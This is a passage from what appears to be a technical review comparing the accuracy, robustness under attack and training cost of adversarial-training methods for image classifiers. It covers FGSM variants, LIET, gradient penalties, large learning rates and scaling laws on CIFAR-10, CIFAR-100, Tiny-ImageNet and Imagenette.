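| N-FGSM | Stronger noise | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| FGSM | None | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive norm | Norm follows the gradient | 82.18% | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| FGSM-UAP | Start shared between images, consistency penalty | 80.61% | 49.44% | 1.28 |
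| LIET | Attack start without label information, consistency penalty | 80.68% | 49.99% | 1.31 |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier epochs, consistency penalty | 79.72% | 49.89% | 1.33 |
| Adaptive norm with additions | Noisy start, consistency penalty | 78.23% | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| GAT | Guided attack, gradient regularisation | 85.10% | 49.15% | 1.44 |
| NuAT | Consistency penalty | 80.98% | 50.10% | 1.47 |
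| ELLE | Linearity penalty | 77.78% | 32.46% | 1.47 |
| GradAlign | Gradient-alignment penalty | 79.39% | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| PGD | Several steps | 85.35% | 44.33% | 3.48 |
| PGD, averaged weights | Several steps | 82.36% | 50.49% | 3.52 |

The eight other methods in the benchmark reach 38.33% to 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack and use 0.93 to 1.50 times as much compute as FGSM training.

Adapting the norm added 9.5 points to FGSM's robust accuracy and 2% to its training time. The noisy start and the consistency penalty added another 2.9 points, but they raised the relative training time to 1.42 and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. The finished method is competitive, but LIET is better on all three measures in the table. Mehouachi and Jabari's method leads LIET only under PGD-50, by 56.12% to 55.97%.

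In their control run, they kept the noisy start and the consistency penalty but replaced the adaptive norm with the ordinary FGSM step. Two seeds were stable and averaged 49.34%, almost as much as the full method. The third collapsed, with 39.21% at its best checkpoint. The full method therefore gets most of its robustness without the adaptive norm, which seems to help mainly by preventing failed runs. The adaptive norm doesn't always prevent them on its own, since training on CIFAR-100 with the same setting and no additions collapsed late in the run.

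Moving from FGSM-RS-CS, the fastest method in the table, to LIET gains 1.35 points of robustness and adds 0.40 times the training time of an FGSM run. Moving from LIET to PGD with averaged weights gains another 0.50 points but adds the time of 2.21 FGSM runs. Averaging the weights added 6 points to PGD for about 1% more time, though it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. The stronger noise in N-FGSM added more than 10 points to FGSM with no extra training time. A developer should probably try changes like these, which add little or no training time, before using a longer attack.

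On harder datasets, LIET is a better choice of single-step method than NuAT, and single-step training still comes close to PGD in robustness. NuAT, the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, well below the best methods. LIET reached 26.64% on CIFAR-100, against 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET reached 19.88% and PGD 19.77%, a difference well within the spread between seeds, and LIET took 40% of the time.

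The benchmark has no PGD run with only two or three steps. Qin and colleagues found that four steps gave nearly the same robustness as 16 on CIFAR-10, so a short attack with averaged weights might fill the gap between LIET and the full PGD run. The benchmark also has no run with a gradient penalty on clean images alone. The nearest result is the penalised ResNet-18 of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, with 39.60% at 8/255 after 300 epochs. FGSM-RS-CS scored nine points more after 100 epochs. The recipes differ, and the table in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' paper lists the PGD-3 baseline as trained at 4/255, perhaps a label left over from ImageNet. Still, nine points is a large gap, and single-step training with a stabilising term looks like the better low-compute method for small images at 8/255.

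### A larger learning rate as a free regulariser

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, examine a form of regularisation that adds no passes. An attribution explains a prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it, and here the scores are computed from the input gradient. An attacker can often change the explanation drastically without changing the prediction.

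They train with a learning rate just below the rate at which training diverges. Near the end of training, stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η tends to keep the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights below about 2/η. This curvature limits how sharply the output can respond to the input, so under some further assumptions a larger learning rate leads to lower input curvature.

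The table gives results for networks trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the largest distance an attack produces between the original and changed explanations, after both are scaled to length one. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity | Work per update |
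|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | 1 forward, 1 backward, 1 second-order backward |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Smooth activation, during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
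| Smooth activation, added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. For the ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 means that the attack turned the explanation by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The gradient penalty and the large learning rate gave nearly the same accuracy and sensitivity, but the penalty took about four times as long, more than the 2.5 times expected from the number of passes. Training stopped at a set training loss, so the penalised networks may also have needed more epochs.

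None of these figures measures robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 with a smooth activation added after training has perfectly stable explanations, but its accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing. The comparison also somewhat favours the large learning rate, because Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the other methods at a lower one, at which all of them could train. Testing the same networks with AutoAttack would show whether lower curvature also makes predictions more robust. Ordinary Swin and ResNet models have had accuracies close to zero under strong attack, so a large learning rate alone is unlikely to replace a penalty or adversarial training at the usual budgets. But trying one takes almost no extra compute, and a penalty might need less weight if the learning rate had already lowered the curvature.

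### Spending compute on size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much robustness adversarial training can gain from more compute. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's robustness from its size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images among them. A developer can use such a formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more data.

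According to the scaling laws, the leading CIFAR-10 models had used more compute than their robustness required. By allocating compute better, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less compute in training and 70% less at inference. Their largest training run reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier record. The same laws predict that robustness will grow slowly from there and level off near 90%, so a large further gain from scale alone would be impractical.

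They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. If so, part of the remaining gap at 8/255 comes from how the test defines an adversarial example, and more training should not close that part.

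Progress since then fits the prediction of slow growth. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still cited 74% as the best measured result. Pan and Yao also raise a doubt about synthetic data. Leading models train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and if many of these closely resemble the test images, the measured robustness will be too high for new photographs. Pan and Yao cite a 2025 study they both co-authored as evidence of this bias, and therefore exclude synthetic data from the benchmark. Testing the same models on newly collected photographs would help to separate real gains from those due to resemblance to the test set.

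Scaling laws for gradient penalties would be useful too. Replacing PGD-3 with the penalty frees enough computation to train on 1.6 times as many images, or to train a larger network. Published adversarially trained models give a rough estimate of the benefit of size: Swin-L is 3.4 points more robust than Swin-B at 4/255, but needs a little over twice the computation per image. Switching from the penalty to PGD-3 on Swin-B adds 4.5 points for 1.6 times the computation. On these figures, a developer should use extra computation for PGD-3 before using it for a larger network, although the larger network also has better clean accuracy.

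### When the extra compute is worth paying for

A developer who uses only a regularisation penalty gives up the last few points of robustness because they judge the compute saved to be worth more. This is a good choice only if the chosen network trains properly with the penalty, a suitable λ can be found without a long search, and the developer has a better use for the time saved. The perturbation budget used in training must also match what attackers can really do.

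The perturbation budget is probably the most important consideration. At 1/255 and 2/255, the penalty leaves Swin-B so little behind PGD-3 in robustness that using 59% more compute for PGD-3 is hard to justify, unless a PGD-3 model trained specifically for those budgets is much better. The choice is closer at 4/255. At larger budgets the gap widens, which strengthens the case for training with an attack. The benchmark suggests that this attack need not have many steps, provided that something keeps single-step training stable.

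Supporters of strong attacks can reply that a developer trains a model once and may then use it for years. Neither method makes the finished model slower, so a few extra days of training can be a small part of the total compute it uses. This argument is convincing for a widely used model, but less so for a research group that trains hundreds of models or a company that retrains every week on new data.

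Model size affects the hours saved more than the percentage saved. In the benchmark, a PGD run on CIFAR-10 takes just under two hours and LIET takes 43 minutes. Few developers would accept a less reliable method to save 74 minutes on a single model. For a network that needs a week on eight processors, a saving of 37% is more than two and a half days, and for much larger networks it may determine whether developers train for robustness at all. However, large networks are also the most likely to run short of memory for second derivatives, which would reduce the penalty's advantage where the saving matters most.

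A gain in average accuracy matters more in some uses than in others. At 4/255, an attacker with full access defeats the penalised Swin-B on 48% of images and the PGD-3 model on 44%. If the attacker can try three unrelated images and needs only one success, the chance of success is about 86% against the first model and 82% against the second, so the extra training makes little difference. It matters more when the attacker has to alter one particular image, or when people have to spend time reviewing each failure.

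Neither model is good enough if even one successful attack would be unacceptable, and training against a longer attack would not change that. The developer would need a robustness certificate, which so far covers only much smaller perturbations, or a system that does not depend on the classifier being right.
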